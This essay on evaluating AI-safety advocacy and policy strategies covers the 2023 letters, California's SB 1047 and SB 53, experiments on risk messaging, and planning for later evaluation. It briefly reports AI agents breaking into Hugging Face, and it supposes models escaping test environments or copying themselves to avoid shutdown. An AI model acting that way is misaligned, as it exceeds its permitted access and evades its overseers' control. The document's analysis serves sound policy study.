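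Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions, media work and local organising, and Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Supporters of cap and trade, which limits total carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit, campaigned for more than ten years. They had the support of large environmental groups, big businesses and a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcomes may have been mainly luck.

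If two equally good campaigns each have a 50% chance of success, there is a 50% chance that one succeeds and the other fails. But the health and climate campaigns may not have been equally good. The sociologist Theda Skocpol blamed the environmentalists' strategy, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). Her *Naming the Problem* (2013) contrasts the health reformers' investment in coalitions with the climate reformers' reliance on bargaining among insiders. She knew which campaign had failed when she looked for its mistakes, so hindsight may have made them seem more important. With only two cases, nobody can rule out either chance or strategy as the explanation.

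### Judging the advocates instead of the campaign

Because luck matters so much, Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge all their grants together over many years and to expect most to fail. They would also rather evaluate organisations than campaigns. A good organisation attracts talented people, notices when politics is shifting, and changes tactics when the old ones stop working.

Judging grants together helps only to a limited extent. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants and all of them fail. This would happen 36% of the time if each grant had a 5% chance of success, and 12% of the time if each had a 10% chance, so it is only about three times as likely with the weaker grants. This calculation assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently. AI campaigns do not, because one famous product or accident can help all of them in the same year, so 20 grants may provide little more evidence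 than two or three.

Holley, Carr and King, writing in the same magazine for the Walton Family Foundation, replied that funders can measure advocacy. The foundation had paid for two reports on teaching, written by a non-profit called the New Teacher Project. The plan for the second report was to count press coverage and then downloads. The education secretary, Arne Duncan, cited both reports in public. Holley and colleagues considered his citation of the first report clear, objective evidence of impact.

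Duncan's speech shows that the report reached him, but he may have cited it because it supported a policy he already favoured. Coverage, downloads and citations are surrogate outcomes, so the foundation still needed evidence that they led to different policies. Evaluators who follow a formal model also use their own judgement when they choose what to measure (Stanford Social Innovation Review). Still, the foundation agrees with each group beforehand on who will change what, by when and by how much, which makes it harder for either side to redefine success quietly.

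### Dividing the credit for a law

Suppose three groups campaign for a law and it passes. If the law needed all three, each can claim 100% of the effect, and the claims add up to 300%. If any two would have been enough, each group's counterfactual impact is zero, even though the law would have failed if none of them had campaigned.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a method from game theory that always divides exactly 100% of the credit. Imagine that the groups join the campaign one at a time. Each group's contribution is whatever its arrival adds to the result, and its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over every possible order of arrival:

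Shapley value of group A = average of [V(earlier groups + A) − V(earlier groups)]

V is the value a set of groups would achieve together. Here it is 1 if the law passes and 0 if it fails.

Three groups can arrive in six different orders. If the law needs all three, the last to arrive secures it, and if it needs only two, the second does. Each group is last in two of the six orders and second in two others.

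| | Counterfactual impact of each group | Total of those claims | Shapley value of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law needed all three groups | 100% | 300% | 1/3 |
| Any two groups were enough | 0% | 0% | 1/3 |

Shapley values are useful for sharing credit afterwards, such as when three funders want to report their results without counting the same law three times. They can also discourage people from crowding into one project. In Sempere's example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. A joint project needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit, while each donor could produce 10 units separately. If both look only at counterfactual impact, they will prefer the joint project, because each can claim all 15 units. They then produce 15 units in total instead of 20. The Shapley value of each donation to the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who compared Shapley values would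 work separately.

But a funder can't use Shapley values to decide what to do next. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. Alice would now add 15 units by joining him and 10 by working alone, so she should join, even though her Shapley value in the joint project is still 7.5. Similarly, suppose two campaign groups already have enough money. A grant to a third group secures the law if all three are needed and achieves nothing if any two are enough, but the third group's Shapley value is one third in both cases. A funder needs to know what would happen with and without her grant, given what everyone else is likely to do.

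The shares also depend on who counts as a separate participant. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders persuade more people to use a government's vaccination service. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies.

The method also requires more knowledge of unobserved outcomes than a simple counterfactual does, because someone has to estimate what every combination of groups would have achieved. Three groups have eight possible combinations, only one of which actually occurred. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* describes a 2026 campaign by more than 130 groups against a federal bill that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. For 130 groups, the number of combinations has 40 digits.

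### The letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That November, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched an institute to test advanced models.

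The pause letter failed at its stated aim, since no leading laboratory paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he said this to show that an earlier draft of the letter had got its facts wrong. An evaluator who checked only for new training runs might have mistakenly credited the letter.

ChatGPT is the main rival explanation for the summit. It is also a confounder, because it alarmed both the people who wrote the letters and the governments that read them.

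| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Mid-March 2023 | The British government announces a taskforce on large general-purpose AI models |
| Late March 2023 | The pause letter appears |
| April 2023 | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 19–21 May 2023 | The G7 group of rich democracies agrees to hold talks on generative AI |
| 24 May 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
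| 30 May 2023 | The extinction statement appears |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit |
| November 2023 | The summit takes place and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

The order of events counts against the strongest claims for the letters. The government had planned the taskforce before the pause letter appeared. Six days before the extinction statement, Downing Street said that Sunak and the three company heads had discussed "existential threats" at their meeting, so the statement can't have introduced his government to the idea. *Big bang, low bar* also describes discussions of existential risk in the White House and Downing Street before the summit. Sunak responded publicly to the statement the next day, but he had probably begun planning the international summit more than a week before he announced it.

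The letters more plausibly influenced what the summit was about. ChatGPT gave governments reasons to worry about copyright, disinformation and jobs, and the G7's plan for talks in May dealt with subjects like the first two. The Bletchley summit concentrated on AI that could escape human control or help people make weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that this focus had a 70% chance if warnings about catastrophe had influenced the government, and a 20% chance if the government was only reacting to ChatGPT. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so an evaluator who was 50% confident that the warnings mattered would become 78% confident.

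Those warnings did not come only from the letters. The company heads who met Sunak had worried about dangerous AI for years. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor, to chair the taskforce. He had published his own essay in April calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The Future of Life Institute had also organised an open letter on AI safety in 2015, before ChatGPT existed, and no government summit followed. Most plausibly, ChatGPT made ministers want to act, and people who had spent years studying extreme risks then influenced what the ministers did. The two letters probably added to the pressure, but their separate effect cannot be measured from the public record.

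Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament that September. Her speech proves that the statement reached a powerful person, but not that it changed what she did. The same is true of Duncan's citation of the teaching report.

### A vetoed bill and the law that followed

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. Three advocacy groups sponsored it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53.

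| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must publish and follow one | Large developers must publish and follow one |
| Serious harm | Developers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No such general duty |
| Shutting a model down | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Safety incidents | Developers report them within 72 hours | Developers report most of them within 15 days |
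| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

There is good evidence that SB 1047 helped lead to SB 53. When Newsom announced his veto of SB 1047, he said that leading AI researchers would help the state develop better rules. Their group published its report in June 2025. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the report's recommendations, and Newsom's office cited the report when he signed the law. It would be surprising for Newsom to announce the experts' work while explaining his veto if SB 1047 had played no part. Teles and Schmitt describe a similar case, the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, which failed to change the American constitution but led to court decisions that achieved much of what its supporters wanted.

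Other conditions had also changed by 2025. The largest developers had already published safety policies, so requiring such policies by law added little burden for them, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it formalised existing practice. In July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. These changes may have been necessary for SB 53 to pass, but they don't explain why its contents came from a report that followed the veto.

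When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and whose main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. His stated objection therefore can't fully explain why he treated the two bills differently. SB 53's lighter duties and the companies' weaker opposition probably mattered more.

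Whether the defeat of SB 1047 was useful depends on what it is compared with. If nobody had introduced the bill, California would probably have had no law like SB 53 by September 2025. If Wiener had instead begun with something as modest as SB 53, it might have passed in 2024, and in that case asking for too much delayed the law by a year. But the long fight over SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look moderate, so the modest bill might have met more resistance if it had come first.

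SB 53's effect on company conduct is harder to see. The law makes a developer's published safety plan legally binding, but developers can change their plans if they publish the reasons. It was in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change.

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security Project Action, also sponsored SB 53. Encode then helped organise a letter by AI company employees in July 2026, and both groups signed another letter, to the Senate, in September. Teles and Schmitt would have funders look for this persistence. An evaluator judging these groups in October 2024 by their latest campaign would have recorded only a defeat.

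### What messages about AI risk do to opinions

Researchers can test a message by showing it to hundreds of people chosen at random and not to others, which they can't do with a campaign for a single law. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, five about its present harms or five about its benefits, while a control group saw none.

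Headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a borderline result that did not recur in the third. Every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

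In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages drawn from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. The method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them, first or last, would persuade people to act.

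Trippenbach and colleagues also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build public demand for regulation. But searches are a poor way to judge a letter aimed at governments. The summit happened without much public interest in extinction, so advocates may have reached ministers without first persuading voters.

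The most persuasive message may also change with events. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Conservatives and liberals both responded well to a story that began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to the break-in, and ended with possible catastrophes. The break-in gave campaigners a real example that Trippenbach and colleagues' messages could not have used.

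A message that makes a danger feel closer may not change what people want governments to do. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some participants wrote a story with an AI system about how a policy problem would affect their own lives, while others read an expert's story on the same subject. One experiment involved 1,007 people and was about cuts to science funding. The other involved 894 people and was about cyberattacks on satellites. Personal stories made the danger feel closer by almost the same amount in both, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). But they raised support for the policy by only 0.16 in the science funding experiment, compared with 0.54 in the satellite experiment. Some of that difference may come from changes the researchers made to the questions between experiments.

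A change in attitudes is also several steps away from a change in policy. In an experiment, researchers can make sure people see a message and usually ask for their views soon afterwards, and no opponent answers back. If a real campaign reaches 10% of voters and changes the minds of 5% of them, it has persuaded one voter in 200. For policy to change, those voters then have to care enough to act, and politicians have to respond.

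Many people already hold the views that campaigners want them to hold. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. No federal law required one at the time, so a lack of public agreement was not the obstacle. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. A campaign that moved AI up that list could influence politicians without changing anyone's opinion about off switches.

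### The employees' letter and the summer of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years.

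Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably to the letter. This is poor evidence that the letter changed the companies' positions, because some of their leaders had signed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. When Amodei made his own proposals for pacing AI in September, he cited the Hugging Face attack.

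The letter may have worked less directly. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed it, thought it would create "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. If many employees privately want a way to slow down but each expects colleagues to object, nobody speaks up. A public list of 1,000 names shows them that others share their view. If the letter had this effect, later proposals from inside the companies should mention it or come from people who had kept quiet before.

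It is hard to credit the letter for what Congress did because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only a week earlier. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and another pair announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. The published letter can't have prompted the first bill, which was introduced five days before Gold reported on the letter. The pair who announced the second bill cited the attack as an example of the danger.

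On 15 September, ten members of the House from both parties urged their leaders to act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that they relied on the companies' disclosures of recent incidents. Their organiser, Don Beyer, also mentioned warnings from people inside the industry, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. The next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards, also citing the incidents and several whistleblowers (ARI, 2026). The advocates used the attack to make their case, so even politicians they persuaded were partly responding to the attack.

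The attack probably influenced the bills on shutting down AI systems and controlling agents more than the letter did, since those bills address what went wrong at Hugging Face. A law about automated AI research, the letter's own subject, would be better evidence of the letter's influence. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was revising the Frontier Act, a bill on audits of AI developers that she had introduced in July with Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that the new version would require companies to disclose and audit the use of AI to build new models with little human help. If this change had a 40% chance of happening with the letter's influence and a 20% chance without it, the likelihood ratio is 2. The second figure can't be much lower, because Amodei and others had also been warning about such research.

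Advocates may have made the attack more politically important. They had organisations, contacts and proposals ready when it happened, which is how Teles and Schmitt expect years of quiet work to produce results. To estimate the size of this effect, an evaluator would need to imagine how Congress would have responded to the same attack if no campaigners had ever approached its members.

By December, the midterm elections had become another possible cause of any later AI law. Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question asked about both together, so some of these voters may have been thinking about data centres near their homes rather than dangerous AI.

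### How advocacy could make things worse

Passing a weak law can hurt a cause by making a stronger law less likely. Teles and Schmitt warn that modest laws often satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, while campaigners are too tired to keep pushing. Suppose a weak AI law would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 2% and a strong one by 20%. Without the weak law, the strong one has a 30% chance of passing, so the expected cut is 6%. If passing the weak law lowers that chance to 20%, the expected cut falls to 5.6% (20% of 20, plus 80% of 2). If it lowers the chance only to 25%, the expected cut rises to 6.5%.

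California's SB 53 could encourage national legislation or provoke a backlash against state laws. The federal bill that more than 130 groups opposed in 2026, which would have frozen state laws for three years, may have been partly a reaction to laws like SB 53. Teles and Schmitt note that early successes can mobilise the opposition. But state laws can also encourage national ones, as state welfare reforms did in the 1980s and early 1990s. Trahan's revised Frontier Act would override state laws that are less strict than the federal rules but allow stricter ones.

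Warnings can also provoke a backlash, in which more people dismiss the danger because of them, but neither of two possible examples is clear evidence of this. In September 2026, after several company heads had called for slower development, President Trump described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax", but he already opposed strict AI rules. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated, but the Lords may simply have found the arguments weak.

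According to Hoes and Gilardi, critics also suspect that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by drawing attention to imagined future abilities instead of demonstrated harms. A company that calls its product a possible threat to humanity also makes it sound extraordinarily powerful. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement helped it reach governments and the press, so their signatures could have both spread the warning and advertised their products.

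Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are fairly good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers forget present harms. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that institutions could still shift their funding, expertise and regulatory attention away from those harms. A minister has only so many officials, and those preparing a summit on catastrophic risks can't spend the same hours on biased hiring software. Whether that is a loss depends on what the officials would otherwise have done and on how likely the catastrophe is.

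## What can be done in advance so that a strategy can be judged later?

Planners can settle in advance much of what evaluators would otherwise argue about later, although they can't make the counterfactual observable. For example, Open Philanthropy could have added a page to its list of questions about the OpenAI grant, stating which answers would count as failure and what it expected OpenAI to do without the money.

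### The causal chain and the baseline

A planner can begin by writing down how the strategy should lead to its aim, which evaluators call a theory of change. According to *Theory of Change*, an article on evaluating complex health programmes, people can test it by measuring an indicator for each expected step.

*Using theories of change to design monitoring and evaluation of community engagement* describes how a research institute in Malawi joined the steps in its theory of change with the words "so that". A campaign for a law on seat belts in school buses might write that volunteers will meet 30 legislators by March, so that ten of them sponsor a bill by June, so that the legislature passes it by the following May, so that fewer children die in crashes. Each step except the last has a date and something to count, and the last needs a date too.

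If the campaign fails, the chain helps to show where. If the volunteers met only four legislators, the failure is weak evidence about whether such meetings persuade anyone. If they met all 30 and nobody sponsored the bill, the meetings didn't work. The campaign also can't claim afterwards that it only wanted to raise awareness.

In ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, recommends noting the assumptions and risks behind every link between a strategy's activities and its intended outcomes. He also separates what planners control (holding the meetings) from what they influence directly (the legislators they meet) and what they influence only indirectly (deaths in crashes). Planners usually understand the indirect part least, though it contains the outcome they care about.

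Planners should next write down the baseline. They know best what they would otherwise do at the time they choose a strategy, and their memory of it may change once they know the result. The campaign could write that it would otherwise spend the money on driver training, and that it sees a 30% chance of a similar law within five years anyway. It should also collect figures on crashes from before the campaign, since some may be impossible to recover later. If other states could serve as a comparison, planners can choose them now so that nobody can later pick the states that make the law look best. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) suggests specifying how to form comparison groups for a difference-in-differences or synthetic control study before anyone collects the follow-up data.

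### Choosing the tests before seeing the evidence

For each link in the theory of change, the planner should state which observation would show that the link has failed and which rival explanations an evaluator should check. White and Phillips (2012) found that several methods for studying a small number of cases center on a theory of change and a set of alternative explanations.

Without a commitment made in advance, researchers tend to report the tests that worked. *Of Bias and Blind Selection* (Jacobs, 2019) reviewed 58 articles that used qualitative evidence, some alongside statistics, and were published in leading journals in 2015. None reported finding no support for its main hypothesis, and only one pointed out an observation that went against its conclusions. If each article had had even a 10% chance of finding no support, the chance of seeing no such result in 58 articles would be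 only 0.2%.

Trying many tests also produces false successes. If each test has a 5% chance of finding a pattern that isn't there, the chance that at least one of k independent tests does so is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. An evaluator who checks 20 signs of a campaign's influence and reports only the best one therefore provides very little evidence that the campaign had an effect.

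One option is preregistration, in which researchers record their questions, tests and methods in a dated public registry before they see the evidence. It began with experiments and statistics, but Haven and Van Grootel (2019), in *Preregistering qualitative research*, considered whether it could also make qualitative work more credible. The Center for Open Science, which promotes open research practices, describes a template developed by surveying qualitative researchers in rounds until their views converged. Researchers can still follow up surprises, as long as they label those findings as exploratory.

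According to Jacobs, how much credibility preregistration adds depends on three features of the evidence:

- Researchers could not have seen it yet. Sealed cabinet papers qualify, but a famous speech does not.
- It is independent of what they already know. If a minister has said in public that a campaign persuaded her, predicting that her memoirs will say so is hardly a new test.
- They can describe the test precisely. "The minister will show interest" would fit almost anything she does.

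Planners have an advantage here over historians, because most of the evidence about a future strategy doesn't exist yet.

A stronger version also sets the likelihoods in advance. In the process-tracing example, the minister's private letter had a 30% chance of turning up if the campaign had won the minister over and a 3% chance if it had not. An evaluator who is 25% confident in the campaign and sets these figures before searching commits to lowering her confidence to 19% if she finds no letter. If she sets them only after an unsuccessful search, she can decide that ministers never write such letters and stay at 25%.

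She has about a 10% chance of finding the letter, which would raise her confidence to 77%. If she doesn't find it, her confidence would fall to 19%. The average of the two, weighted by the chance of each result, is 25%, the same as her confidence before the search. She can't expect a fair test to raise her confidence on average, so if every possible result would raise it, she has made a mistake.

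Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) call their version of this approach contribution tracing and illustrate it with a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. According to BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, contribution tracing sets explicit criteria for collecting evidence and reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

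### The decision record and the judge

To guard against outcome bias, decision-makers should keep the kind of record described earlier, with a probability for each link in the chain. If a chain has five links, and each has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, multiplying the probabilities gives the whole chain a 33% chance. A team that calls every step "likely" may not notice that its own estimates make failure more likely than success. If the campaign fails, a funder can see from the record that the planners knew the odds, and can judge whether the aim was worth a one-in-three chance. The record should also include forecasts for the rejected options.

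The plan should specify who will judge the strategy, when, and what they may see. An outsider is less likely than the planner to excuse a failure, but needs access to the files, a budget the planner can't cut, and more freedom to publish evidence than METR had at Anthropic. Setting the dates in advance stops supporters and critics from picking the year that best suits their case.

A long evaluation also needs a named successor for everyone with a duty in it, because the organisations involved may change or close before it ends. Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019), in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects*, discuss a study of CDC, a British state-owned investor, that was planned to run from 2018 to 2028. The Department for International Development commissioned the study, but the government merged that department into another in 2020, and CDC took a new name in 2022.

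### Getting opponents to agree on a test

Supporters and critics can also design the test together, which is known as adversarial collaboration. They agree beforehand on what would change their minds and by how much. Neither side can then dismiss the method when it dislikes the result.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) had 22 people who disagreed about AI work together to find questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring their views closer. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

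The sceptics and worriers moved little towards each other during the project. They expected that learning the answer to one of their best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of 20. The project had few participants, and others might have found better questions. But the result suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about matters that events before 2030 would not settle, such as how the world would respond to dangerous AI over many decades. Early results will probably not win over such critics. They are more likely to settle narrower disputes, such as whether companies will obey a law, because the answer is known sooner.

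### Building comparisons into the strategy

Planners can sometimes set up a strategy so that they can estimate part of the counterfactual from real cases. They can introduce a measure in stages, so that those still waiting show what happens without it. They can pilot it in some places first. If they have more suitable candidates than they can serve, they can choose among them by lottery.

In 2008 Oregon could offer public health insurance to only some of the roughly 90,000 people on its waiting list, so it held a lottery. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein et al., 2012) compared people who won the lottery with those who lost. After about a year, the winners were using more health care and had less medical debt. The lottery shared out the places fairly, and it also avoided the confounding that would have arisen if officials had chosen the sickest applicants.

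Campaigns can also choose their targets at random. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole worked with a campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan and randomly chose which state legislators constituents would phone. The calls raised the chance that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points.

| Design | AI laboratory | Campaign | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce it in stages | Give a new safeguard to groups of users in random order | Start work in different states on different dates | Bring agencies under a new rule one at a time |
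| Run a pilot | Try outside audits on some projects first | Test a message in two cities | Try a reporting system in one region |
| Draw lots among equal candidates | Choose which internal teams get extra safety reviews | Choose which undecided legislators volunteers will call | Choose which licensed companies to inspect first |

These designs mostly test parts of a strategy, because nobody can randomise a single decision such as withholding chips from China or founding Anthropic. But American officials could choose at random which foreign data centres to inspect and learn whether inspections reduce smuggling.

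The comparison also fails if the waiting group reacts early, as Chinese chipmakers reportedly did before the Dutch and Japanese controls began. With only four or five agencies or states, chance could easily produce a difference between the groups even if the order is random.

### Contribution analysis

If no comparison is possible, an evaluator can use contribution analysis, which Mayne developed for programmes where an experiment isn't practical. It checks the written chain against evidence, in six steps:

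1. State the causal question, how much confidence the decision requires, and what else could influence the result. If the programme is too small to have mattered, stop here.
2. Write the theory of change, including its assumptions and risks.
3. Gather existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and the other influences.
4. Assemble a "contribution story" and look for its weak links.
5. Collect new evidence on those links.
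6. Revise the story, and return to the fourth step if it is still weak.

One of Mayne's examples is a project to improve planning at agricultural research organisations. The theory is that trainers run workshops, the organisations try new planning methods and then adopt them permanently, management improves, and the research becomes more useful. If the organisations held the workshops but dropped the new methods, the theory failed at the adoption step. If every step occurred, the evaluator still has to check whether pressure from donors would explain the change just as well. She can conclude that the project contributed to the change if the theory is reasonable, the work took place, the expected steps followed, and she has accounted for the other influences.

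Contribution analysis differs from impact evaluation, which the Evaluation Cooperation Group's *Attributing Outcomes to the Project* defines as measuring the net change that a project caused, usually by constructing a plausible counterfactual. Mayne wrote in 2011 that contribution analysis "does not involve a counterfactual-based argument" (quoted in Nielsen and Lemire's *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, 2026). A campaign can therefore pass every step of a contribution analysis even if a rival group would have won the same law that year.

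In *Clearing the fog*, Befani (2016) argues that the traditional estimate of a net effect can't capture the many factors behind a policy change, and that evaluators should instead establish whether a clearly defined process took place. This is often easier to answer, but a funder choosing between two campaigns still needs to know how much difference her money would make.

Ton and colleagues describe an evaluation of a programme supporting Ethiopian businesses that also tried to estimate the size of its effect. The evaluators surveyed firms to get a range for the programme's effect on profits, used case studies to find the industries where it had helped, and entered the results into a model of the economy to get low and high estimates of new jobs. The range relied partly on comparing supported firms with unsupported ones, so this method still needs a comparison group. For programmes that work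 only in combination with others, Ton and colleagues think one programme's share of the effect cannot be quantified.

Itad (2018), an evaluation consultancy, reports criticism that evaluators using the method often don't test the causal links rigorously. Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced users, Delahais and Toulemonde, who found the method so demanding that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. A planner should therefore identify the two or three links that matter most and reserve the evaluation budget for testing them.

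### What these practices cost

Once staff know that a number will decide their funding, they have a reason to raise the number instead of improving what it is meant to measure. Volunteers with a target of 30 meetings may visit the 30 legislators who already agree with them. An evaluator can make this harder by interviewing a random sample of the legislators. The European Evaluation Society suggests that advocates who can't control a policy change can measure their own capacity to influence it. Capacity is easier to measure, but a capable organisation may still change nothing.

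Some plans have to stay secret at first. A government can't publish which weaknesses in a rival's economy its embargo is meant to exploit, and a campaign doesn't want opponents to know which legislators it considers persuadable. These planners can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. Changing even one comma would produce a different code, so they can release the document years later and prove that nobody has altered it. The registry should also show how many plans each planner has filed, so that nobody can write several contradictory plans and reveal only the one that matched events.

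Many organisations prefer vague plans because critics could quote a precise one to show that it was wrong. Funders can change this by requiring predictions and by not punishing every one that fails, since planners who expect to be punished for any failure will predict only what they are sure to achieve.

Written plans can also make people slow to adapt. Health research teams in Bangladesh, India and Uganda wrote theories of change in 2011 and revised them about halfway through their project, drawing on two years of experience. According to *Using Theories of Change to inform implementation of health systems research*, the teams found that the new versions better reflected how the parts of their work affected one another. *A theory of change for community interventions to prevent domestic violence* notes that such revisions seem to be uncommon. Planners can change a plan without losing its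 value as evidence if they date each revision, give the reason, and keep the old version.

### How advocates use theories of change

Ho, van Wessel and Tamas (2020), in *The Hidden Life of Theories of Change*, interviewed 13 advocates and managers in a Dutch government-funded programme in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They found that advocates used their theory of change for general direction rather than to guide daily choices. When an unexpected opportunity came up, advocates checked the document mainly to see whether there was a strong reason not to take it.

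The theories kept long-term aims steady and helped partner organisations divide the work, but some local partners found the general version from headquarters incomprehensible or unworkable. The documents also left out much of what advocates thought made their work effective, including personal relationships, a feel for what works, and enthusiasm. Some omissions were deliberate because, as several advocates said, "nobody wants to share their networks".

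People at every level wanted a simple theory. Ho and colleagues warn that detailed theories may please donors while making it harder for advocates to respond to events. They want donors to look at how people use a theory instead of holding them to its contents. This is evidence about what 13 people in one programme found useful, and it doesn't show that advocates with simpler theories achieve more. One of the three researchers worked for Hivos, which helped run the programme.

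Their advice is compatible with precise tests, because a plan can be strict about a few results and flexible about how to reach them. The bus campaign can commit to getting ten sponsors by June and let its staff decide whom to call each morning.

### A specification for an AI incident-reporting law

Suppose a law takes effect in some country on 1 January 2028. The law gives developers of the most powerful AI models 72 hours to tell a new incident office when one of those models causes serious harm or nearly does, for instance by breaking out of a test environment. All the figures below are invented.

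The strategy is meant to work as a chain of steps. Developers report serious incidents so that the office can find the weakness behind each one within 30 days and warn everyone. Other developers then fix the same weakness within 60 days of the warning. As a result, fewer incidents repeat a known weakness by the end of 2030, and AI causes less harm.

**The baseline** is that existing rules continue and developers otherwise disclose what they choose. In 2027, auditors check companies' internal records with their permission and find that governments had heard of 30% of serious incidents. Disclosure might have improved without the law, so forecasters also estimate that the figure would be 45% in 2028 under the existing rules. The law "works" if, in 2030, there are at least a quarter fewer repeat incidents than there would have been under the existing rules.

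**The predictions.** A supporter and a sceptic of the law agree on three predictions and on how likely each is to come true.

| Prediction | Date | Chance if the law works | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers have reported at least 70% of the serious incidents in a random sample of their internal records | End of 2028 | 90% | 50% |
| Developers who get the office's help first fix a weakness in time at least 15 percentage points more often than those who wait | End of 2029 | 60% | 10% |
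| The share of incidents that repeat a known weakness is no more than half what it was in 2028 | End of 2030 | 60% | 30% |

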